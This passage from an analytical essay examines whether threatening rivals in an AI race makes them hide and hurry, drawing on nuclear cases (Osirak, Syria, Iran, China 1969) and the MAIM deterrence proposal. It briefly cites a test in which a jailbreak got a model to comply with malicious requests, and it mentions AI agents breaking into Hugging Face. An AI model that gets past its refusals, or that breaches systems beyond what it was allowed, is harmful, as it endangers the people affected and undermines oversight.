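Such officials don't need to be fanatics. Suppose a follower is sure to lose if it plays safe, but will win if it drops its precautions unless that causes a disaster, which has probability *p*. Gambling is worth 1 − *p* and losing is worth 1 − *e*, so the follower gambles whenever *p* is less than *e*. Even with a modest enmity of *e* = 0.3, it would accept a risk of up to 30 percent. If it also thinks the leader's own system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, it will accept up to 37 percent,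 because playing safe no longer rules out a disaster. A careless leader therefore makes its followers willing to take more risk even before it threatens them.

Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. A government that reasoned like Compton would have an enmity well below 1, and threats would affect its caution less. But Compton was considering a risk of killing everyone, and a frightened government may doubt that AI poses such a risk.

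### How much of its lead a leader can spend

Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of a lead depends on the United States being far enough ahead to slow down during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. He expects this to be the most dangerous period. He also expects a comfortable lead to let Washington negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

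Part of this argument is hard to dismiss. *Against racing to AGI* reports the view that alignment research depends on access to advanced systems, because results from weaker systems may not apply to them and because capable AI might do some of the research. If that is right, a month of safety work late in development is worth more than the same work done years earlier, and only a developer with a lead can pause at that stage without being overtaken.

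The plan works only if the lead lasts until then. A leader also can't use its whole lead for safety work. Suppose it has a seven-month lead and insists on staying at least three months ahead, which leaves four months for safety. If a threat makes the follower hurry and the lead shrinks to 4.2 months, as in an earlier example, only 1.2 months remain for safety. A 40 percent drop in the lead therefore cuts the time for safety by 70 percent.

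If a leader's threats drive a follower to hide its progress, the leader can also end up with less time for safety work, even when hiding slows the follower down. Suppose a leader wants to be 90 percent sure of finishing first, and its estimate of its lead is normally distributed around seven months. If the standard deviation is one month, the leader has to hold back about 1.3 months and can spend 5.7 on safety. If the follower hides and the standard deviation grows to four months, the leader has to hold back 5.1 and can spend only 1.9. Even if hiding also slows the follower by two months, so that the expected lead grows to nine, the leader can spend only 3.9 months on safety, compared with 5.7 before the follower hid.

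Supporters of preemption could argue that a leader that knew it could stop a follower with a last-minute attack could use its whole lead for safety work, without holding any of it in reserve. This would be an advantage only if the leader could find the follower's project in time, and threats made in advance encourage followers to hide their projects.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. Katzke and Futerman add that China might not attack an American project if it expected to win the race itself, but it would expect this only if the race were very close, which would leave the United States no lead to spend on safety. A lead long enough to allow time for safety work may therefore provoke an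 attack.

A leader does not automatically use its lead for safety. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and cites a report that it had broken the promise. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would do better, since the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern about alignment. A threat that shortens the lead does not reduce safety work if the leader would have used none of that lead for safety.

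### Competitor clauses and safety tests

Some developers' safety rules take competition into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so included announcing the change and remaining more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

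Anthropic's revision is close to Aschenbrenner's argument in reverse, since a company with a large lead might still stop, but one without it would carry on. If other developers think the same way, anything that shortens leads, including a follower's response to threats, also makes them stop less often. However, these clauses concern commercial competition, much of it between American companies that have no reason to fear air strikes from each other. They show that developers let competitors' progress affect their precautions, but not what further effect a military threat would have.

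Rendall and colleagues observe that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already warn that regulation would make the United States lose ground to competitors. This argument doesn't depend on anyone threatening the United States, because the United States is ahead.

Tests of Chinese models have found weaker safeguards. In September 2025, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's refusals. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8 percent. The center belongs to a government competing with China, and the models are now old. The test also measured compliance with malicious requests rather than misalignment, so it can't show which country's systems are more likely to pursue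 goals of their own.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index of summer 2025. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failed, while Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. But xAI and Meta, both American, got Ds. Differences in company culture and national regulation could explain much of this spread. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to one of the American companies with a better grade.

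None of this evidence shows that threats, rather than something else, caused weaker safety practices. DeepSeek had fewer chips and a smaller staff than its American rivals, and it released its models openly, any of which could have reduced its safety work. A better test would compare developers' precautions before and after a threat, using similar developers that had not been threatened as a control. The reaction to the CNAS report of August 2026 might eventually allow a rough version of this test, if Chinese companies keep publishing enough about their testing for outsiders to notice a change.

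### Threatening only unsafe projects

A leader could try to avoid these effects by threatening only projects that neglect safety, which would give followers a reason to take more care. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) refers to proposals, including one from the AI Futures Project, to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's AI capacity.

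Suppose a follower has an enmity of 0.8. If it is careful, it has a 30 percent chance of beating the leader and its system is 95 percent safe. If it is careless, it has a 50 percent chance and its system is 80 percent safe. Whenever the follower loses, the leader wins safely, which the follower values at 0.2. The expected value of being careful is then 0.425 and of being careless 0.5, so the follower will be careless. Suppose the leader then threatens to attack projects it believes are careless, and an attack ensures that the follower loses. The leader would attack 60 percent of careless projects and, by mistake, 20 percent of careful ones. The expected value of being careful is now 0.38 and of being careless 0.32, so the threat makes the follower careful.

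The leader's judgement doesn't have to be very good. If the leader catches 60 percent of careless projects, the threat works as long as the leader attacks fewer than about 47 percent of careful ones. Raising the follower's enmity to 0.9 barely changes that figure. So the reply is stronger than critics of preemption might expect, provided the leader can tell the two kinds of project apart.

If the leader can't tell careful followers from careless ones and attacks both equally often, carelessness remains the better choice for a follower whatever the rate of attack. Telling them apart is much harder than finding a data centre. Satellite images can't show whether a laboratory has tested a model for hidden goals, or whether managers listened to the results. A follower could also publish an impressive safety policy and ignore it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals observe a developer's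 internal capabilities only after a delay, when it deploys them. If the system is dangerous, punishing the developer after deployment could be too late.

The follower also has to believe that the leader would spare a careful project that was about to overtake it. A leader that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage has a reason to attack even if the rival tests its systems well, and could easily find some fault in the rival's safety practices to justify the attack. If the follower expects this, being careful would slow it down without protecting it. The leader could make its promise to spare careful projects more believable by publishing a safety standard in advance, letting outsiders judge compliance and meeting the standard itself. Meeting it would be difficult for a country whose own developers reserve the right to relax their precautions when a competitor gets too close.

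## What nuclear programmes did when threatened or attacked

States have bombed, sabotaged and threatened rivals' nuclear programmes since the Second World War. How the targets responded is the best available evidence on whether a follower in an AI race would hide its work and speed up when threatened. A country can make a bomb from plutonium, which is produced in a reactor, or from highly enriched uranium, which is usually produced with centrifuges. A reactor is large and hard to disguise, while centrifuges can fit in a tunnel. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that members without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them. Outsiders can therefore often tell when a programme becomes more secretive.

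### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's French-supplied Osirak reactor before it had started operating. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), in December 1979 Saddam Hussein had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb. After the strike he freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

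Iraq also hid the programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet security service, taught Iraq to disguise and disperse its plants. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study, reports that the planners' target list had two nuclear sites when the American bombing of Iraq began in 1991, and that UN inspectors later found more than 20.

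The growth figures suggest a much larger effort, but they don't measure how fast the programme progressed. Staff grew more than 17-fold and the budget 25-fold, yet Iraq had no bomb a decade after the strike. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) describes "gross inefficiencies" in the programme. Other events could also explain some of the growth, including the war with Iran and the rush for a weapon after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Reiter relies partly on former Iraqi scientists who disagree with each other, and some of their colleagues accuse one, Khidhir Hamza, of exaggerating.

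Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter also disagree about Iraq before the strike. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack set off a new covert weapons programme. Reiter thinks a similar claim by Imad Khadduri, another of the scientists, is probably overstated, and argues that the attack strengthened an existing commitment. An order from Saddam is compatible with either view, since a ruler can want a bomb for years before anyone organises a serious effort to build it. What happened after 1981 is less disputed. The Duelfer Report, the American government's inquiry into Iraq's weapons, found that the loss of the reactor "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

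Supporters of the strike say it delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated the delay at as much as 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best argued, points out that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was much harder, and that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began.

How long the strike delayed Iraq depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced. The CIA estimated 1 kilogram a year, Iraq 2, France 4 and Israel 8, and the most compact bombs need about 5. If the reactor had started up in early 1982 and nobody had noticed Iraq diverting plutonium, Iraq would have had enough for a bomb within eight months at the Israeli rate, or by early 1987 at the CIA's. Jafar expected the covert programme to have enough uranium for one bomb in 1993 or 1994, so on these assumptions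 the strike delayed Iraq by at least six years. However, the U.S. Congressional Research Service thought that even an undetected diversion would most likely have taken 10 to 30 years, in which case the strike delayed Iraq by two years at most.

Reiter's main objection is that Iraq couldn't have diverted the plutonium unnoticed. Getting enough for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians on site filing daily reports. It would also have used extra fuel, which only France supplied and could have withheld. On this view, Israel destroyed a reactor that Iraq could hardly have used for a bomb, and pushed Iraq into a programme that no inspectors monitored. But the agreement guaranteed French access only until 1989, and Iraq might have turned to secret enrichment anyway once inspectors got in its way. Reiter accepts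 this possibility but argues that the attack probably made Iraq turn to secret enrichment sooner.

Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict fits this evidence best. The strike closed one route to a bomb, but by 1991 the slower route Iraq took instead had brought it to the verge of being able to build one. Israel gained some time but knew less about Iraq's programme afterwards. The strike might now look like a failure if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait, which led to the war and the inspections that ended his programme.

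Other countries also learned from the attack on Osirak. Reiter writes that North Korea and Iran, like Iraq, tried to disperse and conceal their nuclear sites after 1981. An attack on one follower's project can therefore make later followers' projects harder to find.

### Syria after 2007

On 6 September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria that North Korea had helped to build. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the site within weeks and put up a new building there. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in 2008, but refused them access to three other sites. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. Syria didn't retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor.

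Syria is the best example of an attack that ended a programme. Unlike Iraq, Syria depended on a foreign partner and had no large nuclear workforce of its own to redirect. The International Security policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks may increase the danger when the target already has advanced nuclear capabilities, and Syria had few. Israel also stayed silent about its raid until 2018, which let President Assad pretend that little had happened, whereas boasting about it might have forced him to respond.

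The Syrian case is less conclusive than it looks, because civil war broke out in 2011, three and a half years after the strike. Iraq took about that long after the Osirak strike to start its covert enrichment programme, so that strike might also have looked like a success in late 1984. Assad may have given up the bomb for good, or the war may have taken away his means before he tried again.

### Iran since 2025

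Iran responded to sabotage before anyone bombed its main nuclear sites. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges, and Iran began work on a replacement inside a nearby mountain. In April 2021 another attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, cut power to the enrichment plant at Natanz. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and close to the 90 percent that weapons typically use. President Rouhani called this an answer to the attack. Iran was negotiating over its programme at the time and may have wanted leverage, but this is still one of the clearest examples of a country advancing its nuclear programme after sabotage.

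Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium when Israel's bombing campaign began on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks, which hit enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, thought the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to get a weapon, CNA reported that November in *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile verification*. He added that a country with the knowledge and technology could rebuild what it had lost.

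Iran became more secretive almost immediately. Inspectors had visited its nuclear facilities nearly every day before the strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, but Iran then barred them from the bombed sites. Access partly recovered. By November 2025, according to IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had missed. The United States and Israel began a new war on 28 February 2026, and inspectors' known visits since then have been to the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian uranium. They went there from 1 to 3 June, as Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, reported, and again in September. (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) counts September's as the only visit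 since June 2025, but the IAEA's own statement of November 2025 contradicts this.)

In November 2026 the IAEA still couldn't locate the 440.9 kilograms of near-bomb-grade uranium, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. The near-bomb-grade uranium may not have moved far. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* says that the agency and Western powers believe most of it is intact, and that diplomats think much of it has been in tunnels at Isfahan. But it would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, so inspectors could account for nine-tenths of it and still miss enough for one.

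Iran blames threats for its refusal to let inspectors return. It told the IAEA that talks on inspections couldn't resume amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by President Trump to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, which it said could turn inspectors into spies. These complaints may be partly a pretext, because missing uranium gives Iran something to bargain with. But both rounds of strikes followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Iran therefore has some reason to fear that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. Its behaviour is good evidence that the threat of another attack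 can prolong secrecy, though an earlier attack had made that threat unusually believable.

The evidence suggests that Iran is not working faster. On 27 October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* also reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, gave Congress a similar assessment of Iran's enrichment programme earlier that year.

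Iran might be holding back because it expects any new plant to draw another attack, as the deterrence model predicts. It may lack the money, equipment and engineers to rebuild during a war, or it may be working somewhere else. Satellites can show construction at a known site such as Natanz, but they can't easily show whether centrifuges are running in an unknown tunnel. *The Washington Post* reported in September 2025 that satellite images showed continued construction at the mountain site near Natanz. The purpose of that construction is unclear, but it is consistent with Grossi's statement because the site isn't one of the damaged facilities.

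An enrichment plant at Isfahan is similarly ambiguous evidence. Iran declared it to the IAEA in June 2025, just before the war, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. They have never been inside and don't know exactly where it is. Because Iran declared the plant before the strikes, it can't be a response to them, but earlier sabotage and threats may have influenced where Iran put it.

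Grossi's statement also casts doubt on Trump's claim that the second war was necessary to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, since the agency had seen no rebuilding. Trump's government gave other explanations, including Iran's missiles and the risk that Israel would attack first. If the nuclear fear was sincere, the war fits the pattern in which hiding makes a leader more likely to strike, because American officials couldn't rule out nuclear work that inspectors weren't allowed to check.

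### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

Iraq, Syria and Iran were all attacked, so their behaviour reflects both damage and fear. In 1969, by contrast, the Soviet Union hinted that it might bomb China's nuclear sites but didn't do so.

China had tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but it had few weapons and no reliable way to deliver them to Moscow. In March 1969 its troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. More fighting followed, and China resisted Soviet efforts to start talks. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Ten days later, American newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had been asking other governments similar questions. In September Victor Louis, a journalist with ties to the KGB, wrote in a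 London newspaper about a possible strike on Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

China prepared for war and also agreed to negotiate. At the end of August its leaders ordered the border regions to mobilise. On 11 September Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport, and they agreed to negotiate over the border. But Chinese leaders feared the negotiations were a cover for a surprise attack. Most of them left Beijing in mid-October, shortly before the Soviet delegation was due, and the armed forces dispersed and went on high alert. The talks opened on 20 October, and no attack came.

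Michael Gerson argues in a 2010 study of the crisis for CNA, an American research organisation, that Beijing took the Soviet nuclear threats seriously only after it learned that Moscow had been sounding out other governments. A state that is bluffing can issue public warnings as easily as one that isn't, but asking third countries how they would react looks more like planning. A follower today might likewise pay more attention to a leader's private conversations with its allies than to its speeches.

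The Soviet threat didn't visibly slow China's nuclear programme. Between the airport meeting and the border talks, China carried out its first underground nuclear test, on 23 September, and tested a hydrogen bomb six days later. It is much harder to tell whether the threat sped the programme up, since these tests would have needed months of preparation.

Dispersal is a little easier to trace. China had been moving industry into remote inland regions since 1964, in a campaign called the Third Front, and the economist Barry Naughton describes a second wave of construction after the border clashes of 1969. But only part of the dispersal can have been a response to that crisis. China undertook the earlier construction because it feared attack by the United States as well as the Soviet Union, and in 1967 it had already begun excavating a plutonium complex inside a mountain at Fuling, in the south-west.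 Fuling also shows how much work concealment can waste. China abandoned the project in 1984, after 17 years, without having produced any plutonium there.

The threat helped bring China to the negotiating table, a limited success for Moscow, but it also gave Beijing a reason to seek help against the Soviet Union. Four Chinese marshals whom Mao had asked to study the international situation advised in September that China could use the rivalry between the two superpowers. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. The hostility between China and the Soviet Union behind this shift was much older than the threat, but Moscow ended up with two rivals that had become friendlier to each other.

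### What the cases have in common

| Case | Threat or attack | Secrecy and dispersal | Effort | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a reactor | Programme went underground and spread out | Grew from 400 scientists to 7,000 | Disputed; no bomb by 1991 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor | Cleared the site; restricted inspectors | No known revival | No known weapon |
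| Iran, 2025–26 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites and threatened more strikes | Barred inspectors from key sites; whereabouts of uranium unverified | No rebuilding seen at damaged sites | Longer, by an unknown amount |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union hinted at a strike | Leaders and forces dispersed; more inland construction | Tests continued; no clear change in pace | Already had weapons |

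Governments in all four cases concealed or dispersed something, but only Iraq clearly put much more effort into its nuclear programme. Concealment was faster than expansion. Syria cleared its site within weeks and Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed facilities at once, while Iraq needed several years to get a large enrichment programme going.

### Studies of many attacks

For their 2010 article *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compared pairs of countries year by year from 1941 to 2000 to find out when one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the other's nuclear programme. Including attacks that never took place matters because a dataset of bombings alone would leave out China in 1969. Attacks and serious plans for them were more likely when the two countries had fought before, their foreign policies diverged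 or the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes attacks as relatively rare.

That study explains which programmes become targets. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined the effects of attacks from 1942 to 2007 by comparing each programme's later progress with an estimate of its progress without the attack. They found that successful attacks delayed programmes by varying amounts, but that the conditions for success might be hard to reproduce. Reiter is more pessimistic. He considers Israel's attack on Osirak the most successful of its kind up to 2005, yet calls its success "dubious". He ranks Iran's 1980 raid on the same reactor and the American-led bombing of 1991 well below it.

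Both views face the problem that attackers choose their targets. In an invented example, 40 of 100 nuclear programmes have very determined leaders, and rivals attack 12 of those programmes and 3 of the other 60. Whether or not they are attacked, 75 percent of the determined programmes later expand, compared with 10 percent of the others. About 62 percent of the attacked programmes therefore expand, compared with only 31 percent of those left alone. Attacks would appear to double the chance of expansion, even though they had no effect on it, because they fell mostly on determined programmes. The finding that past conflict makes attacks more likely suggests that real attackers also tend to target determined programmes, since a country that has fought its neighbour has more reason to want a bomb.

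Selection bias can also make attacks look more effective than they are. A cautious air force may strike only when it has good intelligence and the target depends on one vulnerable building, as in Syria. The results would be weak evidence about attacks on programmes spread across several sites. The dataset could also wrongly count a programme as ended if an attack had driven it entirely into secrecy.

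Many of the attacks also took place during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, which makes it hard to separate the effects of bombing a laboratory from those of losing a war. The cases are not independent either, because Iraq appears repeatedly and later programmes had studied what happened to earlier ones. Even if they were independent, so few cases could easily show a pattern by chance. If attacks led to a larger programme half the time, four in a row would all do so about once in 16 tries.

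The data suggest that attacks can delay a programme, especially one that depends on a single site or a foreign supplier, but don't reliably end it. There is even less evidence about the effect of threats alone, because a government that quietly gives up a project after a warning may leave no record of it.

### How far the record applies to AI

A lead in AI lasts months, while Iraq's programme took years to respond, a difference that favours a leader that makes threats late. In the earlier example, the leader was 12 months from its goal and the follower 18. Concealment slowed the follower by 10 percent and it added 30 percent more effort, which cut the lead to 3.4 months, but only because both changes began immediately. If the follower starts hiding at once but adds the extra effort a year later, the lead is about 6.2 months, slightly longer than if the leader had made no threat. If the extra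 effort is delayed by only three months, the lead is 4.1 months.

AI companies can probably respond faster than Iraq did, because they already have the staff and can move researchers or computing power between projects in days. New data centres and chip factories still take much longer to build. The nuclear record therefore suggests that a leader who made a threat shortly before a breakthrough would lose information about its rivals sooner than it lost lead time. It could lose both if it made the threat several years earlier.

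Knowledge is also easier to copy in AI than in nuclear programmes. When Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor, Iraq had no copy to fall back on. The owner of a trained model can store copies of the file in several places, so an attack on a data centre might not deprive the owner of the most valuable thing in it. Destroying chips would still slow the training of later models, much as destroying centrifuges slows enrichment, particularly for a country that can't easily buy replacements. The nuclear cases probably make an attack on a finished AI system look more effective than it would be, but they are a better guide to attacks on a project that still has most of its training to do.

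Private ownership could change the response in either direction. Saddam could free a physicist from prison and put him to work, whereas a Chinese AI company has investors, customers and employees who can leave. Its managers might respond to a threat by asking Beijing to reduce tensions, since a company that sells its models abroad loses business if it hides them. But a government that believed an attack was coming could take control of the company's most advanced work, making the project more like Iraq's. Unlike the bombed reactors, the leader's target would also be a business that hospitals, banks and factories use.

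AI has no international inspectorate like the IAEA, so a leader relies on its own intelligence gathering and on what companies choose to publish. No treaty obliges Chinese developers to keep releasing their models openly. Iran kept inspectors out despite a legal duty to admit them, so voluntary openness may not last long under threat.

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their sites were attacked, while China now has hundreds. The crisis of 1969 is therefore the most relevant case for a confrontation between the United States and China, even though it is the oldest and China's arsenal was then tiny. The Soviet Union had overwhelming nuclear superiority and didn't attack. Its demand was also fairly easy to meet, because Zhou could agree to border talks without closing any laboratories. China went on testing bombs while it prepared for the talks. An AI leader that told China to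 stop catching up would be asking for far more than the Soviet Union got, from a country much better able to retaliate.

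## When a threat deters rivals instead of provoking them

The Soviet hints of 1969 helped bring China into negotiations, so a threat can sometimes change a rival's behaviour without an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most widely discussed case that threats could also restrain AI projects. Its proposal, MAIM, is named after and partly modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without devastating retaliation.

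### How MAIM would work

According to the argument, a state close to building superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of the system, and may gain a decisive strategic advantage if it keeps control. Its rivals can't accept either outcome, so they will sabotage the project before it finishes, and a state that foresees this has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major AI powers are already in this position, whether or not they have announced it, because frontier projects are easy to spy on and to damage.

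They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. Suppose a leader seven months ahead starts a recursion while its rival continues at the old pace. Two months later, the leader has made 20 months' worth of progress and the rival has made two. The gap has grown from 7 months to 25, so a rival that intends to act has to do so early.

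MAIM's threats escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. The milder steps let a state show growing alarm without starting a war, and Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

Several measures would keep this standoff from turning into a war. States would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They would build large data centres far from cities. They would also stop chip smuggling, because terrorists and reckless governments may not respond to deterrence. Inspections would help them tell a superintelligence project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. AI inspectors might eventually be able to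 report whether a site was complying without revealing anything else about it.

States would also agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, fortification would be a poor investment anyway, because an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

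Hendrycks and colleagues regard the standoff as a temporary arrangement that could lead to an enforceable agreement, which is the best part of their case. They expect voluntary pauses to fail because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. If each side could sabotage a rival that cheated, promises to hold back would be more credible, and states that wanted to develop AI further would have a reason to accept inspections.

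### What a coercive threat needs

A threat meant to change a rival's behaviour has to meet five conditions. Both sides must be able to see the line that the rival is not to cross. The threatening state must be able to act if the rival crosses it, and the rival must believe that the state will do so. The rival also needs assurance that it will be safe if it complies, and it must be able to accept the outcome of complying.

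The last two conditions can matter more than the others, though they get less attention. Suppose, using invented values, that a follower values racing at 80 if nobody attacks its project and at 10 if somebody does. If it values holding back at 60 because a balance of power would survive, it will hold back when racing carries more than a 29 percent chance of attack. If it instead expects the leader to go on to dominate it, and values that outcome at only 20, the chance of attack would have to exceed 86 percent. A leader in this position could do more to deter the follower by offering it a better outcome than by making threats more convincing.

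Deterrence also depends on assurance, the follower's confidence that it won't be attacked if it complies. If a follower that races has a 50 percent chance of being attacked, racing is worth 45 to it. Holding back is worth 60 if the follower is then safe, but only 45 if it still faces a 30 percent chance of attack. In that case the follower has no reason to comply, however firmly it believes the threat.

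### When the leader makes threats to stay ahead

MAIM is mutual, but discussions of it usually have the follower threatening the leader. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* assumes that the United States is ahead and that China threatens sabotage to stop it from achieving total dominance. A leader that threatens its followers to keep its lead is doing nearly the opposite.

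The difference affects how well the threat can be justified. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive" in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence that preserves some balance of power. A leader trying to preserve an imbalance of power can't make this argument.

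Hendrycks and colleagues don't support a bid for monopoly either. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack, and that China wouldn't wait quietly to accept American dictates. But MAIM looked more one-sided in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article that accompanied the paper's release. The article described MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and urged the United States to warn that any rival's destabilising project would provoke retaliation. It accepted that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond to an American bid in the same way. Still, an official in Beijing who read only its recommendations could conclude that Washington wanted the rule to apply only to other countries.

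| What coercion needs | Mutual restraint under MAIM | A leader bent on dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A visible line | Nobody starts an intelligence recursion | Followers must not catch up, so the line moves whenever the leader does |
| Ability to act | Each side can disrupt the other | The leader may have it |
| Belief that the state will act | Each side's survival is at stake | Followers may well believe it |
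| Safety after complying | Inspections and mutual vulnerability offer some protection | The leader could attack later, when nobody could stop it |
| A bearable outcome | A balance of power survives | Lasting subordination |

A leader bent on dominance can meet the second and third conditions but fail the other three. That may be worse than failing all five, because a follower that believes the threat but sees no safe way to comply has strong reason to hide its project, speed it up or fight. Delaney finds it hard to imagine how anything the United States said before gaining a decisive strategic advantage could bind it afterwards. But a leader can make a workable threat without giving up its lead. It could tell its rivals not to start a recursion and let them check that it hadn't started one either, which would offer them an outcome they could accept.

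Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison fits a one-sided threat better than a mutual one, since Iran can't sabotage the American arsenal in return. Iran's secrecy since the strikes also suggests that even if a one-sided threat restrains the rival, it can destroy the visibility MAIM depends on.

### Red lines and warning time

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. An attack crosses a clear line, can be seen coming and can be traced to the attacker. The victim's forces would survive it, their retaliation would almost certainly succeed, and the weapons don't act on their own. Both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM clearly lacks four of these features (the clear line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

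The most serious gap is the lack of a clear line that would justify an attack if crossed, because a state could approach superintelligence gradually, without ever taking a large enough step. Mazarr raised this objection with Rehman and Mueller and develops it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would offer complete dominance or signal that it was time to strike.

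Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

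The example shows that an ambiguous threat can deter, but it concerns an act that everybody already considers hostile. If a developer automates slightly more of its research each month, its own government probably regards that as good business. Reasonable observers could disagree for months about when the work had become fully autonomous. Ambiguity also weakens assurance, because a follower that doesn't know where the line is can't be sure it hasn't crossed it.

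According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, too soon for rivals to respond. They answer that by most projections it would take months or years, and that inspections would allow states to agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would give more warning, but it would also prohibit more ordinary research, and the follower would give up more by complying.

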